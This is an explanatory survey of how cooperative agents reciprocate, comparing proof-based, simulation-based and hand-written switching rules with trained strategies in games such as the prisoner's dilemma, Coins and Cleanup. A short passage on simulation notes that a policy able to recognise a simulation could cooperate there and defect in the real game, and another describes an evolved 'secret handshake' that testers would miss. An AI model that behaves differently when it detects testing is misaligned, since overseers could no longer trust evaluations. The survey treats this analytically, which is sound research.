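Instead of proving what its partner will do, a program could simply run the partner's code and copy the result. This fails when two such programs meet, because each runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simple fix:

1. With a small probability $e$, cooperate without looking at the partner.
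2. Otherwise, simulate the partner's program playing against this one, and make the move it makes.

When two copies meet, the first might simulate the second, which simulates the first, and so on. At each level, the program has a chance $e$ of cooperating immediately, which ends the chain. Each program above then copies the cooperation of the one below it, so both players always end up cooperating. The chance that a chain is still going after $n$ runs is $(1-e)^n$, which falls to zero as $n$ grows. On average a chain takes $1/e$ runs. If $e$ is 0.1, that is 10 runs, and about one chain in 200 goes beyond 50.

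Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat because it starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's move from the "last round", which here is a simulation.

The value of $e$ has to be small enough that a partner can't profit by defecting. Suppose the partner's program cooperates with probability $x$ when it meets the simulating program. The simulating program then cooperates with probability

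$$y = e + (1-e)x.$$

The simulated run and the real one use separate random numbers, so the two programs' final moves are independent. With Axelrod's payoffs, the partner's expected payoff is

$$3xy + 5(1-x)y + (1-x)(1-y) = 1 + 4e + (3-5e)x - (1-e)x^2.$$

A partner who always cooperates ($x = 1$) gets 3, and one who always defects ($x = 0$) gets $1 + 4e$, so always defecting is no better than always cooperating if $e$ is at most 1/2. Full cooperation is the best choice only if $e$ is at most 1/3, because above that a partner can get more by defecting some of the time. The payoff curve bends downwards, so it peaks at $x = 1$ only if its slope there, $1 - 3e$, is not negative.

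The condition follows from what a partner gains and loses by defecting occasionally. When its real move is a defection, it gets 5 points instead of 3. When its simulated move is a defection and the simulating program copies it, the partner loses 3 points, because its real move is usually to cooperate. Copying happens with probability $1 - e$, so occasional defection doesn't raise the partner's average score if $3(1-e) \ge 2$. If $e$ is 0.4, a partner who always defects averages only 2.6 points, but one who cooperates five times out of six averages about 3.02, slightly more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating.

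This is the same threshold as for tit-for-tat in the repeated game ($w \ge 2/3$), with $1 - e$ in place of the discount factor $w$. A partner that defects in the repeated game risks punishment in the next round, while here it risks having already been caught in a simulation.

Unlike DUPOC, the simulating program is slightly exploitable. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates with probability $e$, so its average payoff is $1 - e$ instead of 1. A smaller $e$ reduces this loss but makes the simulations longer.

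The two programs can cooperate even if their designers choose different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria (2022)* considers a simulating program that meets a proof-based FairBot. If FairBot cooperates, the simulating program is certain to cooperate too, whether or not it runs the simulation. So if FairBot's cooperation is provable, FairBot can prove that its partner cooperates, and so cooperates. Löb's theorem then applies as before, and both cooperate.

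### Simulation with more than two players

Oesterheld's program works for two players but not for larger groups. With three players, each simulation would start two others with probability $1 - e$ each, or $2 - 2e$ on average. If $e$ is below 1/2, that average is more than one, and the simulations can multiply without end. Simulating one player chosen at random isn't enough, because if that player defects in the simulation, the program can't distinguish cheating from punishing someone else.

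*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solved this by having each program first draw a random number of imaginary earlier rounds. If the number is zero, the program makes its opening move. Otherwise it simulates all the players in each of those rounds. It controls the random numbers that the simulated programs receive so that each level of simulation has fewer rounds than the one above, which ensures that the process stops. The program can then base its move on the whole history, including who defected first.

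If $e$ is small, the expected running time is infinite, even though the programs halt with probability 1. But many of the simulations are duplicates. If the programs store and reuse the results, the expected time is finite and grows only as a power of $1/e$, provided the rules they apply to the history are quick to compute.

If simulation-based programs can all read the same stream of random numbers, they can support any outcome that gives every player strictly more than the punishment level, including outcomes that need the players to coordinate their random choices. Cooper and colleagues proved that without a shared stream, no simulation-based program can support everything that copy-matching can.

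They illustrate the problem with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14 and leaves them nothing. Two pirates can prevent this by both hiring lawyers, which leaves everyone with 9, but one lawyer has no effect on a defector. Suppose a pirate defects at random three-quarters of the time. Without shared random numbers, the other two run separate simulations, and sometimes only one of them detects the defection. The defector can then expect at least 10.66, so full cooperation isn't an equilibrium of these programs. With shared random numbers, they detect the defection together and can punish it.

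The programs don't always need shared random numbers. If each player's move adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff regardless of what the others do, the programs can use separate random numbers to support any outcome that the players could reach by randomising independently, as long as it gives everyone more than the punishment level. Even with two players, the new programs can support some equilibria that Oesterheld's original couldn't, because they detect departures from a randomised strategy more reliably.

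### What each method requires

| Method | Access to the partner | Computing cost | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy-matching** | The exact text or weights | One comparison | The designers have agreed on one version |
| **Proof-based** | Source code that the proof system can describe precisely | Exponential in proof length for a blind search | A short enough proof exists |
| **Simulation** | A copy that can be run, with its inputs | About $1/e$ runs for two copies | The partner can't tell a simulation from the real game |

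All three also assume, with no way to check, that the disclosed program is the one that makes the real move. Agents can also choose not to disclose their programs. Oesterheld notes that trading firms keep their algorithms secret because their competition is close to zero-sum, so they have little to gain from being understood.

How long a proof search takes depends heavily on where it starts. Critch and colleagues' programs go through strings in alphabetical order, which takes far too long for any proof of realistic length. But if the first string they try is the right proof, they finish in a fraction of a second. An agent could therefore send its partner a proof along with its code, and the partner would only have to check it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) mentions an automated pipeline that writes cooperation proofs in Lean for pairs of programs, so people no longer have to write them by hand.

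This favours engineered rules, because their designers can write them to be easy to reason about. DUPOC rewards only cooperation that it can verify, and Critch and colleagues note that an agent made of "spaghetti code" would get nothing for cooperating. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be impossible to prove much about the output of a large neural network. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, is more pessimistic and calls formal verification of an adversary's general-purpose code "hopeless in practice". Rice's theorem gives a good reason for caution, since it shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given kind of behaviour. But a partner who wants to cooperate has a strong incentive to avoid programs that are hard to verify. The programs in Duclaux and colleagues' Lean library, for example, use a small language built for the purpose.

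Simulation is much more favourable to learned rules. An agent that simulates its partner needs only a copy of the partner's policy that runs, not an explanation of it, so it can reward even an opaque network for cooperating. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* argues that feeding one network's weights into another is impractical, partly because very different weights can produce the same behaviour. Simulation avoids this problem because it runs the network without interpreting its weights.

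However, cooperation is an equilibrium because of two written instructions in the simulating program. A network that ignores its partner's program can get a simulating partner to cooperate, but it gives that partner no incentive to do so. The simplest way to add one is to put the network inside a written rule that runs the simulation, which makes the agent a hybrid of learned and written parts. The designer also has to decide what counts as cooperation. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the program can copy a single labelled move, but in a game like Coins it would have to simulate a long stretch of play and judge whether it amounted to defection.

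Simulation also gives weaker assurance than proof if the real situation can differ from the simulated one. A policy that can read a clock or contact an outside server might recognise a simulation, cooperate there and defect in the real game. Duclaux and colleagues similarly argue that testing a program from the outside deters cheating only if the program can't distinguish the tests from real use. A partner relying on simulation therefore has to control everything the simulated policy can observe, including the random numbers it receives.

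## How much of an engineered rule is hand-written?

In a game like Coins, an agent has to reach coins, recognise cheating and retaliate, and designers have mostly left these skills to training. The hand-written part is usually simple, but it is only a small part of the agent. Designers still tend to describe the whole agent as simple to understand.

### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

Several later hybrids build on Lerer and Peysakhovich's approximate Markov tit-for-tat (2017). Before the game, they train two pairs of policies by self-play, in which learners practise against each other. In one pair, both players receive the sum of the two rewards, so they learn to cooperate. In the other, each player receives only its own reward and learns to act selfishly.

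During the game, the agent starts with the cooperative policy and repeats these steps:

1. Estimate how much the partner gained by its latest move, $D_t = Q(s_t, a_t) - Q(s_t, a_t^C)$. Here $a_t$ is the partner's move, $a_t^C$ is the move that the cooperative policy would have made in its place, and $Q$ is the partner's expected reward if both players cooperate afterwards.
2. Add the gain to a running total, $W_t = W_{t-1} + D_t$.
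3. If the total exceeds a threshold $T$, play the selfish policy for $k$ steps, then reset the total to zero and cooperate again.

The agent computes $k$ so that the punishment makes the partner lose more than $\alpha$ times the running total, where $\alpha$ is a number above 1 that the designer chooses.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, anyone can work this out by hand. With Axelrod's payoffs, a partner who defects against a cooperator gains 2 points (5 instead of 3). If $T$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 1.2, the total of 2 exceeds $T$, so the punishment has to lower the partner's payoff by more than 2.4 points. One round of mutual defection lowers it by 2 points (1 instead of 3). With a discount factor of 0.9, two rounds lower it by 3.8, so the agent defects for two rounds. Unlike tit-for-tat, it then goes back to cooperating whatever the partner did in the meantime.

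Coins has no payoff table, so the agent estimates the partner's gain by simulation. When the partner's move differs from the one the cooperative policy would have made, the agent plays out many copies of the game for a fixed number of turns. Half begin with the actual move and half with the expected one, and the trained cooperative policies choose all later moves. The estimated gain is the difference in the partner's average reward between the two halves. The agent calculates the length of the punishment in a similar way.

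A trained value function would be faster than simulation but less reliable. Any bias in it accumulates in the running total. Cooperative players also never take each other's coins, so a network trained only on their games has no examples of the moves it is most needed to evaluate. Lerer and Peysakhovich got a usable estimate only after a second stage of training that mixed cooperative, selfish and random play.

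### What the theorem assumes

Lerer and Peysakhovich's theorem is about an idealised version of this agent, which punishes any gain above zero. Let $d^*$ be the most that a partner can gain by a single departure from cooperation, and $w$ the discount factor. If, in every state, mutual cooperation is worth over $d^*/w$ more to the partner than mutual selfishness, then the partner does best to cooperate whenever the agent is cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma with $w = 0.9$, the difference must exceed about 2.2 points. It is 20 (30 for cooperating forever, 10 for defecting forever), so the condition holds.

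The proof assumes exact policies and value functions, but training only approximates them. An approximate estimate will sometimes show a gain where there was none, so an agent that punished every positive estimate would keep punishing honest partners. The practical version therefore uses a threshold above zero, which the theorem doesn't cover. A higher threshold tolerates more error but lets a partner keep more of what it gains by cheating.

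The proof also assumes that ways of cooperating are interchangeable. If two pairs of policies each maximise the joint reward, a player from one pair must be able to team up with a player from the other without any loss, and the players must split the reward in the same way. This depends on the game, and training on the sum of rewards can't make it true. If it is false, the players have to agree on how to cooperate as well as whether to.

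The selfish policies must also be best replies to each other, even during a short punishment, but self-play between selfish learners doesn't always reach an equilibrium. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest that, if necessary, a designer could train a policy to find the partner's best reply to the punishment, which would add another learned part to the rule.

### When "cooperation" means one network's habits

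To test the agent in Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich did 100 training runs and then played 1,000 games for each pairing of strategies. They included the strict agent described earlier, which defects permanently after any departure from its own cooperative policy.

| Agent | Score with its own copy | Partner's score if it always cooperates | Partner's score if it is always selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
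| **Unconditional cooperator** | 68 | 68 | 109 |
| **Approximate Markov tit-for-tat** | 63 | 65 | 32 |
| **Strict agent** | 2 | −56 | 3 |
| **Always selfish** | 2 | −56 | 2 |

A partner scores 33 points more by cooperating than by being selfish against approximate Markov tit-for-tat, but 59 points less against the strict agent. The strict agent's written rule, grim trigger, is at least as easy to state as tit-for-tat. An unconditional cooperator did as badly against the strict agent as it would have against an agent that was selfish from the start, although someone who read the rule would expect it to do well.

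The rule is misleading because it doesn't define defection. A player in Coins can often reach the same coin by several equally short routes, and two networks that both learned to leave the other's coins alone may choose different routes. The strict agent treats this difference as defection. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat estimates how much the partner gained by taking the other route, which on average is nothing, so it continues to cooperate. It still scored 5 points less when paired with its own copy than two unconditional cooperators did, probably because it occasionally mistook cooperation for defection.

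A better written condition fixed most of the problem, which is a point in favour of good engineering. But a reader couldn't have told from the wording of the two rules which one would work, because that depended on how much trained cooperators differ from each other. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that out by running them.

### Consequentialist conditional cooperation

Peysakhovich and Lerer removed the estimate of the partner's gain altogether. Their agent, also from 2017, looks only at its own average reward. It cooperates while that average is above a threshold and otherwise plays selfishly. The threshold is

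$$T = (1-\lambda)\,\rho_{CC} + \lambda\,\rho_{CD},$$

where $\rho_{CC}$ is the agent's average reward when both players cooperate, $\rho_{CD}$ is its average when it cooperates with a selfish partner, and $\lambda$ is a leniency setting between 0 and 1. With Axelrod's payoffs and $\lambda = 0.05$, the threshold is 2.85 points per round.

This agent can work even when it can't see what its partner does. In the game Fishery, two players fish on opposite sides of a lake. Young fish are worth 1 point, but if a player leaves them alone, they swim across and mature, and the other player can catch them for 3 points. Neither player can see the other's catch, but each notices if few mature fish arrive.

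The two policies are trained in the same ways as before, and the threshold also depends on them. In a game of limited length, an agent can score poorly through bad luck, so Peysakhovich and Lerer calibrate the threshold by simulation. Alongside the real game, the agent simulates 32 games between two of its trained cooperators and 32 between a cooperator and a selfish player. In their Fishery example, the threshold at each step starts from the 10th percentile of the cooperative scores and moves 5% of the way towards the average score in the games against a selfish player. The designer chooses these percentages, but the threshold they produce depends on how well the trained policies play. A poor cooperative policy lowers the threshold, so the agent tolerates more cheating, while a very good one may lead the agent to punish an honest partner for being clumsy.

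The formal guarantee is also weaker than the one for approximate Markov tit-for-tat, because it applies only in the long run. A partner that always cooperates eventually gets the full cooperative average. A partner that holds the agent's average below the threshold eventually gets no more than it would from mutual selfishness. The proof requires average rewards to settle at the same level from any starting position, and it doesn't limit how long the guarantee takes to hold.

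Whether an agent judges its partner by actual results or by the expected effect of each move can determine whether the partner gains by cooperating. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested this in a modified version of the video game Pong, where a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2, so two cooperators avoid scoring. Against a consequentialist agent, which judges by results, a partner finished 3.3 points better off by cooperating than by being selfish. They then replaced the certain loss of 2 points with a 10% chance of losing 20. The expected loss was the same, but in games of 1,000 steps the agent often noticed the cheating too late, and the partner finished 5.7 points worse off by cooperating. Against approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which judges a move by its expected effect, the partner still finished 2.5 points better off by cooperating.

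For an overseer, though, consequentialist conditional cooperation is the easier of the two to audit. The agent's actual score triggers the switch, so anyone with the game record and the threshold can check whether the agent switched when it should have. The partner may not be able to, because in a game like Fishery it never sees the agent's score.

### Rules about how the partner learns

A designer can also train a network to judge the partner directly. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) trained one cooperative and one selfish policy, and blended them to get policies in between. They then trained a network to estimate how cooperative a player was from a series of moves. The hand-written rule is to respond with a blend slightly more cooperative than the partner appears to be. This avoids switching abruptly between extremes, but it depends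 on a score the network learned from examples of the designers' own policies, labelled 1 for cooperative and 0 for selfish. A partner who cooperates in some other way may not resemble either policy.

All these designs train their policies before the game and then leave them fixed. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché designed learning tit-for-tat for agents that keep learning while they play. A partner may then play badly at first simply because it hasn't learned the game. The agent therefore judges whether the partner is learning to cooperate, that is, whether it uses a learning algorithm designed to maximise an agreed measure of joint welfare, such as the sum of rewards.

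To do this, the agent maintains four estimates and updates them as it plays:

- a cooperative policy, trained on the sum of rewards
- a punishing policy, trained to minimise the partner's reward
- a model of how the partner would now be acting if it were learning to cooperate
- a model fitted to the partner's actual moves, with no assumption about what it is learning.

After each 20-step episode, the agent compares how well the two models predict the partner's recent moves. It repeats the comparison on random resamples of those moves to allow for chance. If the model that assumes cooperation does worse even at the 95th percentile of these comparisons, averaged over recent tests, the agent punishes the partner for one episode.

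Copies of this agent learned to cooperate with each other in both the repeated prisoner's dilemma and Coins, but equally good routes were again a problem. In an earlier draft, *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Clifton and Riché note that the agent would treat a partner as defecting if it took a different but equally short path to a coin. They avoided this by training the policies to stay fairly random, and report that the method needed a fair amount of tuning. In the later version, the agent treats moves of nearly equal value as equal when it judges the partner.

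The earlier draft also has a proof that, under certain conditions, neither owner gains by submitting a different learning algorithm. The proof assumes that each agent can verify whether the other's actions follow the cooperative algorithm. The agents in the experiments had to infer this from play, so the proof doesn't apply to them. Learning tit-for-tat is the hardest of these rules to use for prediction. The test and its cutoff stay the same, but the policy that counts as cooperative changes with every update, so a move that was acceptable early in the game may trigger punishment later.

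### Hybrids from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has changed the learned parts more than the hand-written ones. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) directly extends approximate Markov tit-for-tat so that the agent doesn't need to know its partner's rewards. The agent learns its own value function and a model that predicts the partner's response to each action the agent could take. It then estimates the partner's interests by evaluating its own value function from the partner's position, with the two players' actions swapped. The agent's cooperative policy adds this estimate to its own value, and its defecting policy subtracts it.

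The switch is again a few lines long. At each step, the agent calculates $\delta_t$, the value it expected if the partner had followed the agent's own cooperative policy, minus the value it expects after the partner's actual move. It updates a running total,

$$G_t = \max\{0,\ G_{t-1} + \delta_t\},$$

and defects for a fixed $K$ steps if the total passes a threshold. Because the total can't fall below zero, a partner can't build up credit by behaving well and spend it on cheating later. The designer now sets the length of punishment directly, so a reader can predict that much exactly. But the agent again treats its own policy as the standard of good behaviour, and Morri and colleagues prove no theorem about the partner's incentives.

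The agent worked well in games where cooperation has an obvious meaning. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a joint score of 2 per round. When one of them played against the new agent, the joint score rose to 5.99 out of a possible 6.

The results were less clear in CleanUp-Lite, a small grid game in which apples grow only if someone does the unrewarded work of cleaning a river. Each player can also "zap" the other, putting the other player out of action for five rounds. Paired with an ordinary learner, an agent that used only the cooperative policy reached a joint score of 18 and one that switched reached 16, but the scores varied too much across five runs to rank the two with confidence. The switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with 31,000 for the cooperative one. The written rule specifies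 only that the agent defects for $K$ steps, and training turned defection into zapping. Morri and colleagues suggest learning the switch too in future work, which would remove most of what is still hand-written.

With a language model, the designer can also write the definition of cooperation. For example, Piche and colleagues used a tit-for-tat prompt for one of their games about dividing goods, in which a hand of rock-paper-scissors determines which player values the coins more. The prompt defines cooperation as being honest about one's hand and giving all ten coins to the player with the higher one, and it tells the model to defect if the other player "lied or defected" in the previous round. The model therefore has to recognise a lie. In other games from the same study, a trained agent misstated which hand beats which to claim the coins, and both GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the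 false claim. If a model running the tit-for-tat prompt made the same mistake, it would record a lie as cooperation and continue to cooperate.

| Design | What the designer wrote | What came from training |
|---|---|---|
| **Approximate Markov tit-for-tat** | Running total, threshold, formula for the length of punishment | Cooperative and selfish policies, and through them the estimate of the partner's gain |
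| **Consequentialist conditional cooperation** | Comparison of reward with a threshold, leniency settings | Cooperative and selfish policies, and through them the value of the threshold |
| **Wang and colleagues' agent** | Instruction to be slightly more cooperative than the partner, formula for blending policies | Cooperative and selfish policies, network that scores the partner |
| **Learning tit-for-tat** | Statistical test, cutoff, one-episode punishment | Cooperative and punishing policies and two models of the partner, all still changing during play |
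| **Reciprocal Q-augmentation** | Running total, threshold, fixed length of punishment | Value function, model of the partner, cooperative and defecting policies |
| **Tit-for-tat prompt** | Definitions of cooperation and defection, instruction to copy the partner | Interpretation of the prompt, judgment of whether the partner lied |

The designers also choose the training objective, such as the sum of rewards, but this doesn't ensure that the policy does what they intended. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), some policies trained to maximise the total reward in one game learned to produce the more equal outcome instead, so someone who read only the training objective would have predicted the wrong behaviour. The researchers discarded those runs.

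### How much assurance does the written part give?

A readable switch gives an overseer some assurance even if everything that feeds it is learned. The agent always follows one of two known policies, and the overseer can test each separately. With a fixed punishment length, each punishment ends on schedule however wrong the networks are. If the agent punishes a partner unexpectedly, the overseer can look up the running total, find the moves that raised it and change the threshold without retraining anything. A single network that combined all these functions would provide none of these assurances.

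The partner benefits less, because it mainly needs to know which of its moves will count as defection, and in most of these designs that depends on the learned estimate. Even small errors in the estimate can add up. Suppose a partner often takes harmless detours, and the estimate overstates its gain by 0.01 points each time. After 500 detours, the running total reaches 5 points. If that is the threshold, the agent will soon punish a partner that never did anything wrong, and nobody could have predicted this by reading the rule.

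Stastny and colleagues provide the best evidence that such errors can be large. They tested versions of approximate Markov tit-for-tat in a variant of Coins with more than one reasonable way to cooperate. The players can collect some coins only by stepping on them together, and these coins are worth more to one player than to the other. Always taking the shared coins gives the highest total reward. A fairer arrangement lets the player who benefits less sometimes take a coin of its own. The results were scored on a scale where 0 is a complete failure to cooperate and 1 is the best possible result by either standard. Two agents trained to maximise the total scored 0.82, and two trained to limit inequality scored 0.95.

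When one agent of each kind played together, the score was 0.92 in one assignment of roles and 0.12 in the other. The agents punished some moves as defection even though the moves served a reasonable idea of fairness. The low score probably came from the pairing in which the disadvantaged player took its own coins and a partner focused on the total punished it. Both agents used the same written switch, and a reader could not have told from the switch that their training goals were incompatible.

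The same study also supports using a separate switch. Because the judgment and the response were separate, Stastny and colleagues could add a written step in which the agent first checks whether its partner is following a different standard of fairness and, if so, reconsiders its own. When one agent in the bad pairing had this step, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent had it. The step has two drawbacks: the designer has to list the acceptable standards in advance, and a stubborn partner can always get the one it prefers.

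Tests may reveal an error that is not visible in the written rule. An overseer can run the agent against partners known to cooperate and count how often it punishes them, which is easier when the agent's judgment is a single number at each step. Stastny and colleagues found that simulating far ahead made their agent's estimates so variable that it detected defection where there was none, so they compared immediate rewards instead. But such tests cover only the kinds of cooperation the tester thought to include. An agent tested only with partners trained to maximise the total reward could pass every time and still punish a partner who wanted a more equal split.

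## What does learned reciprocity offer, and why is it hard to inspect?

A hand-written switch needs a cooperative mode to switch to, but some games have no single cooperative mode. In Cleanup, five players eat apples that grow only while somebody keeps a river clean. The group does best when some players clean and others eat, but it can divide the work in many ways, so an agent can't judge a partner by comparing it with a single cooperative policy. Eccles and colleagues raise this problem and also object that written switches assume two players, known rewards and an all-or-nothing response. They add that approximate Markov tit-for-tat has to simulate the game forward, which requires a good model of the game. They trained agents to reciprocate instead of writing the rule by hand.

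### Matching a partner's niceness

Their experiments combine two kinds of learner. Innovators learn only from their own reward. Imitators also get the extra reward term described earlier, for matching the innovator's niceness. The innovator gets no extra reward for cooperating, but it can learn that the imitators soon treat it as it treats them.

In one version, the researchers wrote the measure of niceness by hand. In Coins, an agent loses a point of niceness for each of the other player's coins it takes. In Cleanup, it gains a point for each piece of waste it removes. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, so the score for eating an apple is the number of apples close to it, up to three. Recent actions count more than old ones in all three games.

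In the other version, a network learns what counts as nice. It scores the innovator's action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$n(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $V$ is the future reward the imitator expected before the action and $Q$ is what it expects given the action. An action is nice if it leaves the imitator better off than expected. The imitator uses the same network to score its own behaviour, so the method works only if both players have the same actions, observations and payoffs.

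The hand-written measure is more legible than the learned one. Anyone who has a recording of the game can use it to calculate both players' niceness and check whether the imitator matched its partner. The imitator's policy is still a network, but the standard for its behaviour is public. With the learned measure, even a reader who knows the formula has to query the network to find out whether a particular move was nice.

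Eccles and colleagues examined the network's scores in 100 games of Coins. Taking the imitator's coin scored −0.35 on average, and taking one's own coin or no coin scored very close to zero. This is reassuring, but people already know the right answer in Coins. In a game where they don't, they would have nothing to compare the network's scores with.

### How well the imitators worked

In Coins, both kinds of imitator led to more cooperation than selfish learners achieved, but neither came close to the almost perfect cooperation of an older agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Eccles and colleagues believe the older agent did better because its written rule switches sharply between two distinct modes, which gives a learning partner a clearer signal. They didn't test this explanation, and the older agent also had the advantage of cooperative and selfish policies trained in advance. They gave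 no numerical comparison because they had rebuilt the game.

The imitators did well in the five-player games that the older design can't easily handle. In Cleanup, the innovator periodically set off to clean the river and several imitators joined it. Groups with the learned measure did almost as well as those with the hand-written one.

In Harvest, selfish players stripped the apples early. On average, they picked an apple a tenth of the way through the game, whereas perfectly even picking would average halfway. Groups with imitators also overharvested at first but then recovered. Those with the hand-written measure recovered faster and ended with more apples, probably because their imitators gave the innovator clear feedback sooner. The more legible version was therefore also more effective in Harvest. But someone had to write the measure, and Eccles and colleagues used an approximation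 because, they say, Harvest has no clear measure of good behaviour.

### Looking for reciprocity in trained agents

A rise in cooperation doesn't prove that the imitators reciprocate, so Eccles and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in Cleanup. They trained a graph network on recorded games to predict each player's next action. The network treats players, apples and waste as linked points, and the strength of the link from one player to another indicates how much the first helps predict the second's actions. With the hand-written measure, the link from innovator to imitator averaged 0.97, compared with 0.30 in the other direction and 0.27 between selfish players. With the learned measure, the link from innovator to imitator averaged only 0.35.

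These numbers show that the innovator influences the imitator, but not how, since an imitator that always did the opposite of the innovator could have an equally strong link. The recordings also come from agents that had finished training, when the innovator was mostly cooperating, so they give little evidence of how imitators respond to a partner that stops cooperating. For the learned measure, 0.35 is not far above the selfish baseline of 0.27, and the researchers give no error range for either.

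In the second test, the researchers removed the imitators. They took an innovator that had learned to clean the river, put several copies of it together and let them continue learning. Cleaning and rewards soon fell, so innovators stayed cooperative only while imitators were present. This is stronger evidence because the researchers changed something and observed the result. But an overseer would still not know the imitators' rule, including how much free-riding they tolerate, how long they retaliate, and whether they treat all partners alike. To find out, someone would have to script a partner that stops cleaning at a chosen moment and record what the imitators do next.

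### Trained strategies in tournaments

Training has also produced better strategies than people have for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the game where written rules are strongest. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) ran a tournament of 200-round matches between 176 strategies and repeated it 50,000 times. Trained strategies took the top eleven places, and tit-for-tat never won. The best trained strategy averaged 2.955 points per round, compared with 2.857 for the best hand-designed one.

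Most of the winners came from an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly kept the highest-scoring candidates and made altered copies of them. The top three never defected first, although nobody had specified this rule. They cooperated with strong opponents and quickly retaliated against weak ones that defected.

The trained strategies had an advantage because they had practised against many of the strategies they later met. They lost their lead when each move had a 5% chance of being flipped by mistake. DBS, a hand-designed strategy that analyses its opponent's behaviour and allows for errors, then won with a score of 2.573, compared with 2.534 for the best trained strategy. But DBS is much more complicated than tit-for-tat, so its win doesn't support the case for simple rules.

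In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) later tested whether these results depended on the field of opponents by running 45,600 tournaments with random selections from 195 strategies. Ten of the top fifteen in the standard format were Harper and colleagues' trained strategies, but no strategy did well in every format. Successful strategies tended to be nice and to retaliate, as Axelrod had said. Contrary to his advice, they were also clever and slightly envious, meaning they sometimes tried to outscore their opponents. Strategies trained with noise coped better with unfamiliar formats.

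Such a list is useful to a designer, but a partner can't use it to predict a particular winner's next move. It is also incomplete, since measures of this kind explained about 54% of the variation in strategies' ranks in standard tournaments and 37% in noisy ones.

### Learned rules that people can read

A learned rule can be easy to read if the designer restricts its form before training. Harper and colleagues' top strategy is a table with 64 rows, each giving one response to a combination of the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two moves and the strategy's own last two moves. When they trained a table that covered only the previous round, the result was grim trigger.

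This restriction did not lower scores in the standard tournament, where the table beat the neural networks. It mattered more in the noisy tournament. Among strategies trained for noise, a 64-row table of probabilities scored 2.371, a machine with 16 internal states scored 2.515, and a small neural network scored 2.534. The state machine did nearly as well as the network, and a patient reader can trace it on paper.

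More recently, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, trained an agent with a two-round memory and summarised its table in three rules:

1. If the agent cooperated in the first round and the partner defected, cooperate again in the second.
2. If both players defected in each of the last two rounds, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, copy the partner's last move.

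In a simulated population of 16 strategies, where players copied more successful ones, this rule displaced its competitors and raised the average payoff from 2.900 to 2.938, out of a possible 3.

A reader can predict from these three sentences how the agent will treat a particular partner. Against one that always defects, the agent eventually cooperates every third round, so the partner averages $(5+1+1)/3 \approx 2.33$ points, less than the 3 it would get from cooperation. This prediction is only as accurate as the summary, which covers the "main" patterns in the table.

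*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* took a similar approach to longer memories. It describes a supercomputer search for rules that cooperate with their own copies but never let an opponent outscore them. There are $2^{64}$, or about 18 billion billion, deterministic rules that depend on the last three rounds, and only a tiny fraction qualified. The researchers concentrated on one called CAPRI because they could describe it in plain language.

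Training can produce behavior that nobody designed, even in a strategy whose form is readable. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2017) describes state machines trained to take over a population and resist newcomers. Two of them evolved a secret handshake. One of these machines opens with cooperate, cooperate, defect, then cooperates only if its partner made the same three moves. A tester who used only friendly partners would take it for a defector and miss the group it cooperates with. The handshake is visible in a diagram of the machine's 16 states.

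### Reciprocity in richer games

Small tables don't suit games with moving players and many possible positions, so recent learners still use neural networks for them. In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) trained agents called Reciprocators, which keep a running balance of how much the partner has helped or harmed them. A Reciprocator gets extra reward for helping a partner whose balance is positive and for harming one whose balance is negative. In the game Coins, two Reciprocators learned to collect their own coins, and an ordinary selfish learner also learned to do so from playing with a Reciprocator.

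The formula for this reward is public, but its effect on behaviour was unexpected. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a Reciprocator first learned something like tit-for-tat, then repeatedly swung between cooperating with its partner and exploiting it. This happened because the formula measures help relative to what the partner usually does, so once a partner cooperates reliably, further cooperation earns little credit. The selfish part of the Reciprocator's reward then dominates until the partner starts to defect again.

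Learners can now handle reciprocity among larger groups too. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026), an agent joins a population whose members use reputation to decide whom to help. It must learn whom to help and how to report on others' behaviour, although either choice may affect its own reward only much later, through third parties. By calculating these indirect effects through its models of the other players, the agent reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. Four standard learning methods ended up treating everyone the same whenever the task required them to distinguish between players. The rest of the population followed fixed, written norms, so the result shows that a learner can fit into an orderly society but does not show that learners would create one.

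Trained strategies now perform best in the repeated prisoner's dilemma without noise, and learned agents can reciprocate in group games where two-mode switches do poorly. Methods are harder to rank in games like Coins, partly because studies use different settings. For example, Eccles and colleagues used games of 500 steps, while Zhou and colleagues used games of 32. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) warns that reported cooperation rates depend on the algorithm, the agent's memory and the discount factor together, so a higher rate may not mean a better learning method.

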